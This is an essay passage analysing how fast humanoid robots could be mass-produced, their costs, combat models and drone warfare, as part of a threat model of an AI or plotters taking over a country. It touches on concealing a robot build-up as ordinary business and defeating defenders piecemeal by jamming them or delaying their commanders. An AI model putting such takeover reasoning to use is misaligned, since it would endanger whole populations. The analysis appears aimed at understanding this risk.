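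Todd gets a much larger number by asking what the car industry could make if it switched to robots. The world produces about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. He assumes that a converted plant would turn out half as much machinery by weight:

Robots per year = 90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks converting existing plants might achieve it in less than five years, by analogy with the car makers that switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. Without converted plants, he expects it to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if production doubles every year. It would take 44 years at 30% annual growth, which he treats as a lower bound on the growth rate because many large companies have sustained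 it.

Weight is a poor measure of factory capacity, since someone has to fit every small part together. Floor space gives a much lower estimate. Denain and Rivière calculate that car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, and they expect robot plants to make about 0.09 humanoids. On those figures, the world's car plants have some 900 million square feet and could make 81 million humanoids a year, about a tenth of Todd's number. Even that may be too high, because they base the 0.09 on Agility's target for its RoboFab plant, which now makes at most 0.007 per square foot.

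Parts account for more of the gap. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present supply. Todd says some other input might become a bottleneck, but he doesn't estimate any. The forecasts also cover different periods, though this explains less of the gap. If output of 5 to 10 million a year grew for another two years at the rate of American wartime tank production, it would reach 100 to 200 million, still far below a billion.

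A reader of Todd's newsletter objects that factories are rarely what limits production. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and one missing part can stop the line. The reader also thinks cars are the wrong comparison, because a robot's joints must be as precise as a surgical robot or a chipmaking machine, which workers still build by hand. He expects the move to mass production to take 20 years. His point about suppliers is good, but 20 years seems too pessimistic now that manufacturers ship over 16,000 humanoids in a quarter, although many of those are simple machines.

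Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought Todd's figure was about right for a world without superintelligence. He noted that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. On that basis, he guessed that people who treated robots as the key to winning a war could raise production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. Todd pointed out that this requires a tenfold rise every year for five years, which wartime industry didn't quite manage. At the fastest growth rate among Denain and Rivière's cases, the 4.65-fold yearly growth of American synthetic rubber, the same increase would take seven and a half years.

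Kokotajlo guessed that with superintelligent AI in charge, the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about 12 months. Such an AI would need far less practice to learn manufacturing. He imagined it reading the records of the leading car and robot companies, planning within a week how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and carrying out the plan in another six months. He also argued that most delays must come from how people organise the work, because SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as Blue Origin under the same physical constraints. Todd found a further fivefold speed-up plausible.

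The SpaceX comparison shows that good management can save years, but not that anyone can save nearly all of them. Making a billion robots a year would also require reducer makers, their machine-tool suppliers and mines to expand at the same time. Kokotajlo himself called these estimates wild guesses.

Tesla is now trying Todd's idea on a small scale. It stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and replaced them with a line for humanoid robots. By August it was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). That is quick for a conversion, but the hands are fragile, parts arrive misaligned, and suppliers can't maintain quality at high volume. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in July that this is "not like making a car"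 and warned that production would be extremely slow at first.

Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing and data collection, so shipment counts may miss them. The same counts could miss robots kept by a company that meant to build a force under cover of ordinary business.

### How far prices might fall

Todd expects the cost of a humanoid robot to fall from $100,000 to about $10,000 after a thousandfold rise in output, if each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%. The price might then fall to $1,000, because a humanoid contains only a tenth of the materials in a car. He doubles that estimate to $2,000 in case parts for fine movement stay difficult to make.

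The purchase price of a $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years comes to 38 cents an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds another 38 cents and electricity adds 3 cents, for a total of 79 cents an hour, excluding the computing needed to control the robot. At that rate, an army of 6.8 million robots would cost $47 billion a year, less than France spends on its military. This includes replacing robots that wear out but not those lost in fighting.

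Everything depends on the learning rate, which nobody has measured well for robots. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from other industries, mostly from Nagy and colleagues and from Bloom and colleagues. They give the number of doublings of production needed to halve the cost, which converts to a learning rate like this:

Fall in cost per doubling = 1 − 2^(−1 ÷ doublings needed to halve the cost)

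| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Fall per doubling | $100,000 robot after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | $100–50,000 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | $100–6,250 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | $3,100–50,000 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | $3,100–25,000 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | $9,900 |
| Robots, from ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | $100 |

Todd's 20% is close to the rate for the whole economy. ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its figure for robots. A $100 humanoid would cost less than its own motors and metal, and a learning curve can't continue below the cost of materials unless the materials become cheaper too. At the slow end of the range, a robot would still cost $50,000 after a thousandfold increase in production, and the force for occupying the United States would cost $340 billion.

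Humanoids are too new to have a useful price history. According to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), Unitree sold 5,632 of them from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of them in 2025. The best-known fall in robot prices is in quadrupeds, where Chinese makers undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, but that figure compares different companies' machines and doesn't show how the cost of one machine fell as its maker gained experience.

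Company accounts give a rough idea of what buyers now pay. Unitree took in 867.8 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, or about $24,000 per robot sold. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so it took in at most $31,000 for each. UBTECH's accounts, as Liao reports them, show revenue of about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids, or roughly $110,000 each, including services. Large factory robots may therefore cost as much in China as in the West, and the cheap humanoids are mostly small machines for laboratories and shows.

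In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). Unitree already sells a humanoid for less than that, so the forecast is mainly about whether cheap robots will become capable enough to qualify.

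### The cost of control compute

Todd's estimate of $10 an hour uses a token count based on a guess at how much text a person takes in or puts out, multiplied by ten to allow for video and checking. It was not measured on a working robot. The cost could be much lower if the robot needs only a smaller model, or runs a large one only when something unexpected happens. A robot that had to process continuous high-resolution video might cost more.

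An estimate based on hardware prices is far lower. By Binder's numbers, a $425,000 server has enough computing power to match the brains of more than a hundred workers. Spreading its price over three years gives at most 16 cents an hour per robot, before electricity, which is one-sixtieth of Todd's estimate. One reason for the gap is that Todd used what a company charged for its most expensive model, while Binder used the cost of hardware that might match a human brain. Nobody knows how to turn that much computing into a competent robot, so the 16-cent figure is a hopeful estimate.

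Estimates of how fast the cost is falling differ less. Todd counts only improvements in algorithms, and estimates that they become three times as efficient each year. Davidson and Hadshar think algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The table applies these rates to Todd's $10.

| What improves | Yearly fall in cost | Per robot-hour after 2 years | After 6 years | 6.8 million robots for a year, after 2 years |
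|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips, at Davidson and Hadshar's rates | 2.8-fold | $1.25 | 2 cents | $74 billion |
| Algorithms only, at Todd's rate | 3-fold | $1.11 | 1.4 cents | $66 billion |
| Todd's algorithms and Davidson and Hadshar's chips | 4.2-fold | $0.56 | 0.2 cents | $33 billion |

The choice of rate matters for a few years and then hardly at all. If Todd's rate has held since early 2025, what cost $10 then should cost little more than $1 now. However, all these rates are for a fixed level of ability. Costs will fall much more slowly for an owner who keeps switching to the newest model, which an army may feel it has to do if its enemy also has AI.

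Putting the computer inside the robot replaces an hourly charge for computing with a higher purchase price. A $5,000 on-board computer, an illustrative figure, would cost 19 cents an hour over three years of constant use. According to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, Tesla plans to fit the robot around April 2027 with its AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of the present one. With on-board computing, the owner has to buy a chip for every robot, including those charging or in storage, whereas robots that share a data centre can take turns using its chips. But on-board chips keep working when an enemy jams the radio, and an army would probably think that worth the extra money.

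Robot makers would have to compete for chips with carmakers and data-centre operators. SpaceX and Tesla are building a plant in Texas to make chips for Tesla's Optimus robots and driverless taxis, and for large-scale computing. On Binder's figures, the demand from robots would be manageable. Directing 6.8 million robots would take up to 68,000 servers costing $29 billion, or about 4% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the servers would cost $2.9 trillion, and the supply of chips rather than gearboxes would limit the army's size.

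### Signs of which forecast is right

The first real test of these forecasts comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière's scenario, which assumes no surge in demand, has the world making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. Musk wants Tesla alone to be making 20,000 a week, ETV Bharat reports in *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week By 2027* (2026). That is just over a million a year, twice as many as the world's present supply of reducers allows. Meeting that target would suggest that suppliers can expand much faster than Denain and Rivière expect and, as Todd assumes, that a converted car plant can make far more robots than it made cars. Tesla had been selling only about 30,000 a year of the two car models it dropped.

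Musk's record is a reason for doubt. In January 2025 he promised 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later he reported having several hundred.

Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind the count of 19,100, forecasts slower growth, from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). At that pace, output would double only every 16 months, and reducers might never become a serious constraint. Lee's 10 to 20 years would also start to look reasonable, especially since he doesn't think that period has begun.

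How buyers use robots may be a better early sign of a surge than the number shipped. Theme parks, shops and reception desks account for most of the recent growth, while factories and warehouses are still running trials, according to IT之家. Counterpoint expects industrial use to pick up in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI distinguishes pilot deployment, in which robots do real work within narrow limits, from production deployment, in which they have proved their economic value and meet safety and quality standards. The surge in Denain and Rivière's scenario depends on robots reaching production deployment across a wide range of manual jobs. Large repeat orders from factories would be good evidence that the surge had begun.

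Within about two years, prices should show which estimate of the learning rate is right. If the total number of humanoids ever made keeps doubling every seven or eight months, it will double three times by late 2028. A full-size robot that costs $100,000 now would then cost about $86,000 at a 5% learning rate, $51,000 at 20% and $22,000 at 40%. The comparison only works for robots of the same size and ability, because a maker can also lower its average price by selling smaller ones.

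## Whether cheap machines help an attacker more than a defender

Cheaper robots help governments as well as plotters, so if neither side changes its budget, the balance between them stays the same. Defeating an armed defender becomes cheaper only if the attacker gains more from the lower price than the defender does.

This doesn't apply to every part of a takeover. Guarding a power station against unarmed people takes a certain number of machines, so it gets cheaper when the machines do. But if anyone resists with weapons, the attacker has to win the fighting first.

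### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote two equations that military analysts still use to compare a large force with a better one. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets them out for a battle between red and green units:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting. r and g are their effectiveness, meaning how many enemy units each one destroys in a given time. Each side therefore loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

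rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units. The side with the larger value of effectiveness × number² wins, so analysts call this the square law. The number is squared because a force twice as large fires twice as many shots, and the enemy must also destroy twice as many units to defeat it.

A January 2026 RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, applied the law to future air combat. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's example, in which 300 advanced autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler ones and each advanced fighter is nine times as effective as a simpler one.

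Advanced force: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Simpler force: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The simpler force narrowly wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. It loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300, and if it had started with 900, the two sides would have wiped each other out.

The figure of nine comes from the Me 262, the German jet of 1945, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. RAND's analysts think nine is probably about the largest edge anyone could have against a sophisticated opponent. Vernon argues in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that the edge could be larger. He writes that air battles often end with 10 or 20 losses on one side for each loss on the other, and that the F-15 has shot down 104 aircraft without losing any. Those records reflect better pilots and radar as well as better aircraft.

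To match an edge of nine, the simpler force needs three times as many aircraft, because three is the square root of nine. It is also the cheaper force if:

Price of advanced aircraft ÷ price of simple aircraft > √(effectiveness ratio)

RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, which is well above the threshold of three. At that ratio, the winning force of 950 simple aircraft would be about a third cheaper than the 300 advanced ones (950 units of money against 1,410, if a simple aircraft costs 1). With equal budgets, the simpler side would win against any edge below 22 (4.7 squared).

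However, the figures of nine and 4.7 describe different pairs of aircraft, and nobody has shown that a J-20 is nine times as effective as a Valkyrie. RAND's conclusion is also more limited than the example suggests. According to Homeland Security News Wire's article of the same name, cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage "for some applications", while expensive ones keep important roles.

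This result doesn't favour attackers in particular, because a government can also buy simple aircraft, and usually more of them. Under the square law, an attacker with 1% as many machines as the defender has a ten-thousandth of its fighting strength. An attacker who wanted to win an open battle would be better off with a few excellent machines and a plan to avoid meeting the whole army at once.

### When numbers count for less

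The square law assumes that every unit can see and hit the enemy and that neither side receives reinforcements, as *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) explains. The law leaves out terrain, hiding places and surprise. RAND's example also assumes that all 950 simple aircraft get close enough to shoot.

MacKay works out an alternative to the square law for a small, highly effective force facing a crowd. The small force easily finds targets, but the crowd can't bring all its units into the fight. With RAND's numbers, only about 229 of the 950 simple aircraft would be left when the advanced side had lost half of its 300. Even if the square law applied from then on, the advanced side would win, because 9 × 150² is about four times 229².

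The price threshold therefore depends on how strongly numbers count:

| Fighting strength grows with | Simple aircraft needed to match one advanced aircraft | Is the simpler force cheaper at a price ratio of 4.7? |
|---|---|---|
| The square of numbers | 3 | Yes |
| Numbers | 9 | No |
| Numbers to the power 0.7 | 23 | No |

The last row uses values MacKay reports from an analysis of various past battles. He has little confidence in them because the best-fitting values vary enormously between battles. The square law doesn't fit well either, even for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. RAND's example shows that a cheap force can win, but these equations can't predict whether a particular cheap force will.

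Splitting up an army can matter more than the quality of its weapons. MacKay shows that an army that fights in N separate groups, one after another, has only 1/N of its original strength. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 machines and the defender has 10,000 equally good ones. The attacker would lose a single battle against all of them. But if the defender's machines are in 200 garrisons of 50 and the attacker can fight them one at a time, the attacker wins with about 707 machines left. Plotters could try to create this situation by jamming the army's communications or persuading commanders to wait for orders, but cheaper machines wouldn't help them do that.

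Drones raise a different problem for Lanchester's equations. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that the equations suit guns, which do damage in a continuous stream. Drones arrive in salvos, and a defender can shoot them down on the way. For this kind of fighting, Davis uses the work of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who studied missile battles between ships. In its simplest form, Hughes's equation is:

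Units lost = (well-aimed weapons − weapons intercepted) ÷ hits needed to destroy one unit

Suppose 20 armoured vehicles can each stop two drones at a time, and one hit destroys a vehicle. Together they can stop an attack by 40 drones, but an attack by 60 can destroy all 20 vehicles. A weaker force that strikes first with enough drones can therefore beat a stronger one before it can strike back.

Cheap drones become a threat to the attackers once they have won. Davis argues that an army has to gather its forces to take or hold a place, and that cheap drones make gathering them deadly. Robots stationed around a captured parliament would be easy targets. If one drone in ten hit, the rate Davis uses as an illustration, someone with $450 FPV drones could destroy a $100,000 humanoid for about $4,500. Cheap drones could therefore make a capital easier to seize but much more expensive to hold, if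 those resisting can get them.

Some analysts expect attackers to recover the advantage. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, but argues that drone swarms can make attacks effective again if commanders have a clear idea of how to use them.

### What it costs to stop a drone

A defender can spend far less or far more than the attacker, depending on which weapons it uses. Russia's Shahed-type attack drones may cost around $70,000 each, according to estimates in UA.News' *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year*. The Ukrainian interceptor drones used against them cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Even if only one interceptor in ten hit its target, Ukraine would spend, on average, no more than $20,000 on interceptors for each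 $70,000 drone destroyed.

Armies without cheap interceptors have to shoot down drones with missiles. President Zelenskyy said the United States and its allies used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days of the Iran war this year, more than Ukraine had received in four years of war. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the Pentagon then began talks to buy Ukrainian interceptors. Having those interceptors earlier would not have saved all of the Patriots, because Iran also fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, and a small drone can't catch those.

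The attacker's cost rises as the defence improves:

Cost of each drone that gets through = price of one drone ÷ (1 − share shot down)

Ukraine's overall shoot-down rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). If those rates applied to $70,000 drones, Russia's cost for each one that got through would have risen from about $354,000 to $700,000.

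Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 launched in June and 1,500 in July, while the share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jets in late September. At that rate, Russia has to launch only 2.2 jets for each one that gets through, compared with ten drones at a 90% rate. Stopping a single jet can cost Ukraine from $2,000 to $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026).

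The price of a defence can therefore vary by a factor of 2,000 depending on which type of interceptor works. When Ukraine's defence-technology agency held its first interceptor contest in April 2024, it asked for drones that could engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers are now testing faster interceptors. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to internal Russian documents cited by Zelenskyy.

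Interceptors also need trained crews. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports that of more than 300 Ukrainian air force interceptor crews, 170 shot down no Shaheds in a year, while 66 shot down more than ten each. The air force says many of the unsuccessful crews were new. Sensors and communications matter too, so a government that bought a large stock of interceptors on the day of a coup would get little use from them.

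Defenders may also lose more than they save by buying slightly inferior interceptors. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes simulated battles in which an attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger when the defending drones' weapon range fell below a threshold. The exact threshold applies only to that simulation, but the result shows why a defender can choose badly by looking only at the price per machine.

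Jamming can be cheaper still, because one transmitter can block the signals of many drones without using ammunition. It works well against drones with human pilots. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were of this kind and depended completely on their radio links. An AI that runs on board doesn't need the link, so autonomy takes away one of the defender's cheapest protections. The defender can make its own interceptors autonomous too, but many still depend on radio. In three of the four units that have destroyed the most Shaheds, pilots fly Sting interceptors remotely.

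An attacker can also make a good defence expensive by mixing cheap weapons with better ones. Keating recommends this to the United States for a war in the Pacific in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*. The defender must either use up interceptors on slow drones or let the drones through and save them for missiles. Attackers can try this against a capital, although plotters who want to rule a city have reasons not to wreck it.

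Recent wars are better evidence that cheap weapons help weaker sides resist than that they help them conquer. Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the Iran war in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"). American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, yet over 39 days Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. The United States did not achieve its aims. Ukraine, which has no conventional navy, used uncrewed boats to force Russia's Black Sea fleet to disperse, according to RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*.

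On land, Ukraine's cheap air defence is helping to slow the Russian advance, according to an Atlantic Council analysis by Mykola Beleskov, summarised in Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council*. Shooting down reconnaissance drones makes it harder for Russia to aim its artillery and prepare attacks. In none of these cases did the weaker side take control of its opponent's country. An AI or a group of plotters would have to take control of a country, and cheap drones in the hands of the population could make that harder.

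### Catching up with a richer defender

An attacker who is too weak to win now might still win later if its factories grow faster than the defender's. A toy model shows how long this could take. Let A be the attacker's industrial capacity and D the defender's, and let each double at a constant rate:

Years to catch up = log₂(D / A) ÷ (1 / attacker's doubling time − 1 / defender's doubling time)

An attacker that starts with 1% of the defender's capacity needs 6.6 doublings to catch up if the defender doesn't grow. If the attacker's capacity doubles every year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for an automated economy, that takes 6.6 years. If the defender's capacity also doubles every two years, it takes about 13 years. If both double every year, the attacker never catches up.

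| Attacker's starting position | Defender doesn't grow | Defender doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the defender's capacity | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 10% of the defender's capacity | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1%, then seizes a tenth of the defender's capacity | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |

When an attacker seizes factories, it gains what the defender loses. In the last row, the seizure changes the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 8 to 1 in a single day. Seizing weapons could make this calculation irrelevant, because the attacker might not need any factories before it struck.

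A head start also lets the attacker catch up sooner. Suppose the attacker's capacity doubles every year, while the defender's doesn't grow for three years and then doubles every two years. The attacker catches up in about 10 years, instead of 13 without the head start. If the defender instead matched the attacker's growth after those three years, the attacker would stay at 8% of the defender's capacity. The defender's growth rate after it notices the attacker matters more than whether it notices a year earlier or later.

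These figures compare factories, not armies, and leave out weapons the defender already owns. They also assume that an attacker with 1% of a country's industry can buy whatever it can't make. Real growth would be less regular, and the defender could tax the attacker's factories, take them over or bomb them.

The defender would have a long time to do so. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so a business with 1% of it would add $26 billion a year before the race began. After five doublings, it would add more than $800 billion. Nobody could hide a business that large, though its owner could claim to be making warehouse robots.

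Russia's drone factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, show that seeing a military build-up gives little protection if nobody can stop it. Defence24 reports that Russia made about 2,800 Shahed-type drones there in 2023 and was making 5,800 a month in 2026. Output rose 25-fold in three years, doubling about every eight months. The site grew by 340 hectares in a year, according to Harasym and colleagues, and a Chinese state company supplied 46 tonnes of material for making carbon fibre. News outlets reported the construction and the shipments.

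Harasym and colleagues say Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the jet drones, even though Ukraine was already at war with the factories' owner. People can watch a factory grow and still misjudge what it will make. The episode also suggests that a response takes about two years. Ukraine held its interceptor contest in April 2024, and its interceptor drones began to work at scale in 2026. An attacker whose output doubled every year would have quadrupled it in that time.

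A defender's capacity helps only if it turns into machines that soldiers can use, which might take longer for a government at peace. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that the American military has to overcome to adopt AI quickly, with autonomous drones as the example.

RAND warns the United States against assuming it can keep a lead in military AI, because capable opponents will adapt. Davis makes a similar point: war pushes both sides to keep innovating, so no advantage lasts forever. This is more reassuring about a long war than about a coup, because plotters who hold a capital and control the army may need their advantage for only a few days.

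### Who gains when weapons are cheap

George Orwell argued in his 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb" that expensive, complicated weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. The atom bomb worried him because only a few states could afford to make it.

Scharre's account of the Iran war supports a modern version of this argument. He thinks affordable drones and AI give small states and non-state groups influence out of proportion to their size. Defence24 counts about 450 drone makers in Ukraine, more than 160 of which make only FPVs. A weapon that so many firms can build is hard for any one ruler to monopolise, so by Orwell's test the FPV drone is in the same class as the rifle.

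A ruler with a million cheap rifles still needs a million people willing to use them, and those people can refuse or change sides. Orwell's argument works partly because cheap weapons make the number of people on each side matter more. Cheap weapons don't have this effect if AI controls them. If machines cost $1,000 each and fight on their own, a ruler can buy a million of them for $1 billion without persuading anyone to serve.

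Who makes the machines also matters. Machines are usually cheap only when they are produced in enormous numbers, and Chinese companies already make nearly all the magnets in drone motors and almost all of the world's humanoids. Capable robots will also need AI models that few companies can train, and perhaps data centres that even fewer can afford. Unlike the maker of a rifle, the supplier of a robot's software may be able to change the robot's instructions or shut it down.

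Automation could therefore produce a weapon that is cheap to buy but still favours despotism. The outcome would depend on which machines are needed to win. If small drones with on-board computers are enough, and people can assemble them from parts made in many countries, a population could resist a much richer ruler. If holding a country takes millions of general-purpose robots, the advantage goes to whoever controls the gearbox factories, chips and software updates.

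Orwell claimed that simple weapons help the weak, but only as long as the strong have no countermeasure. In Ukraine, a countermeasure to the Shahed took about two years, and a way around it took a few months. People resisting an automated state would have to keep up with changes like these while their opponent owned most of the factories.
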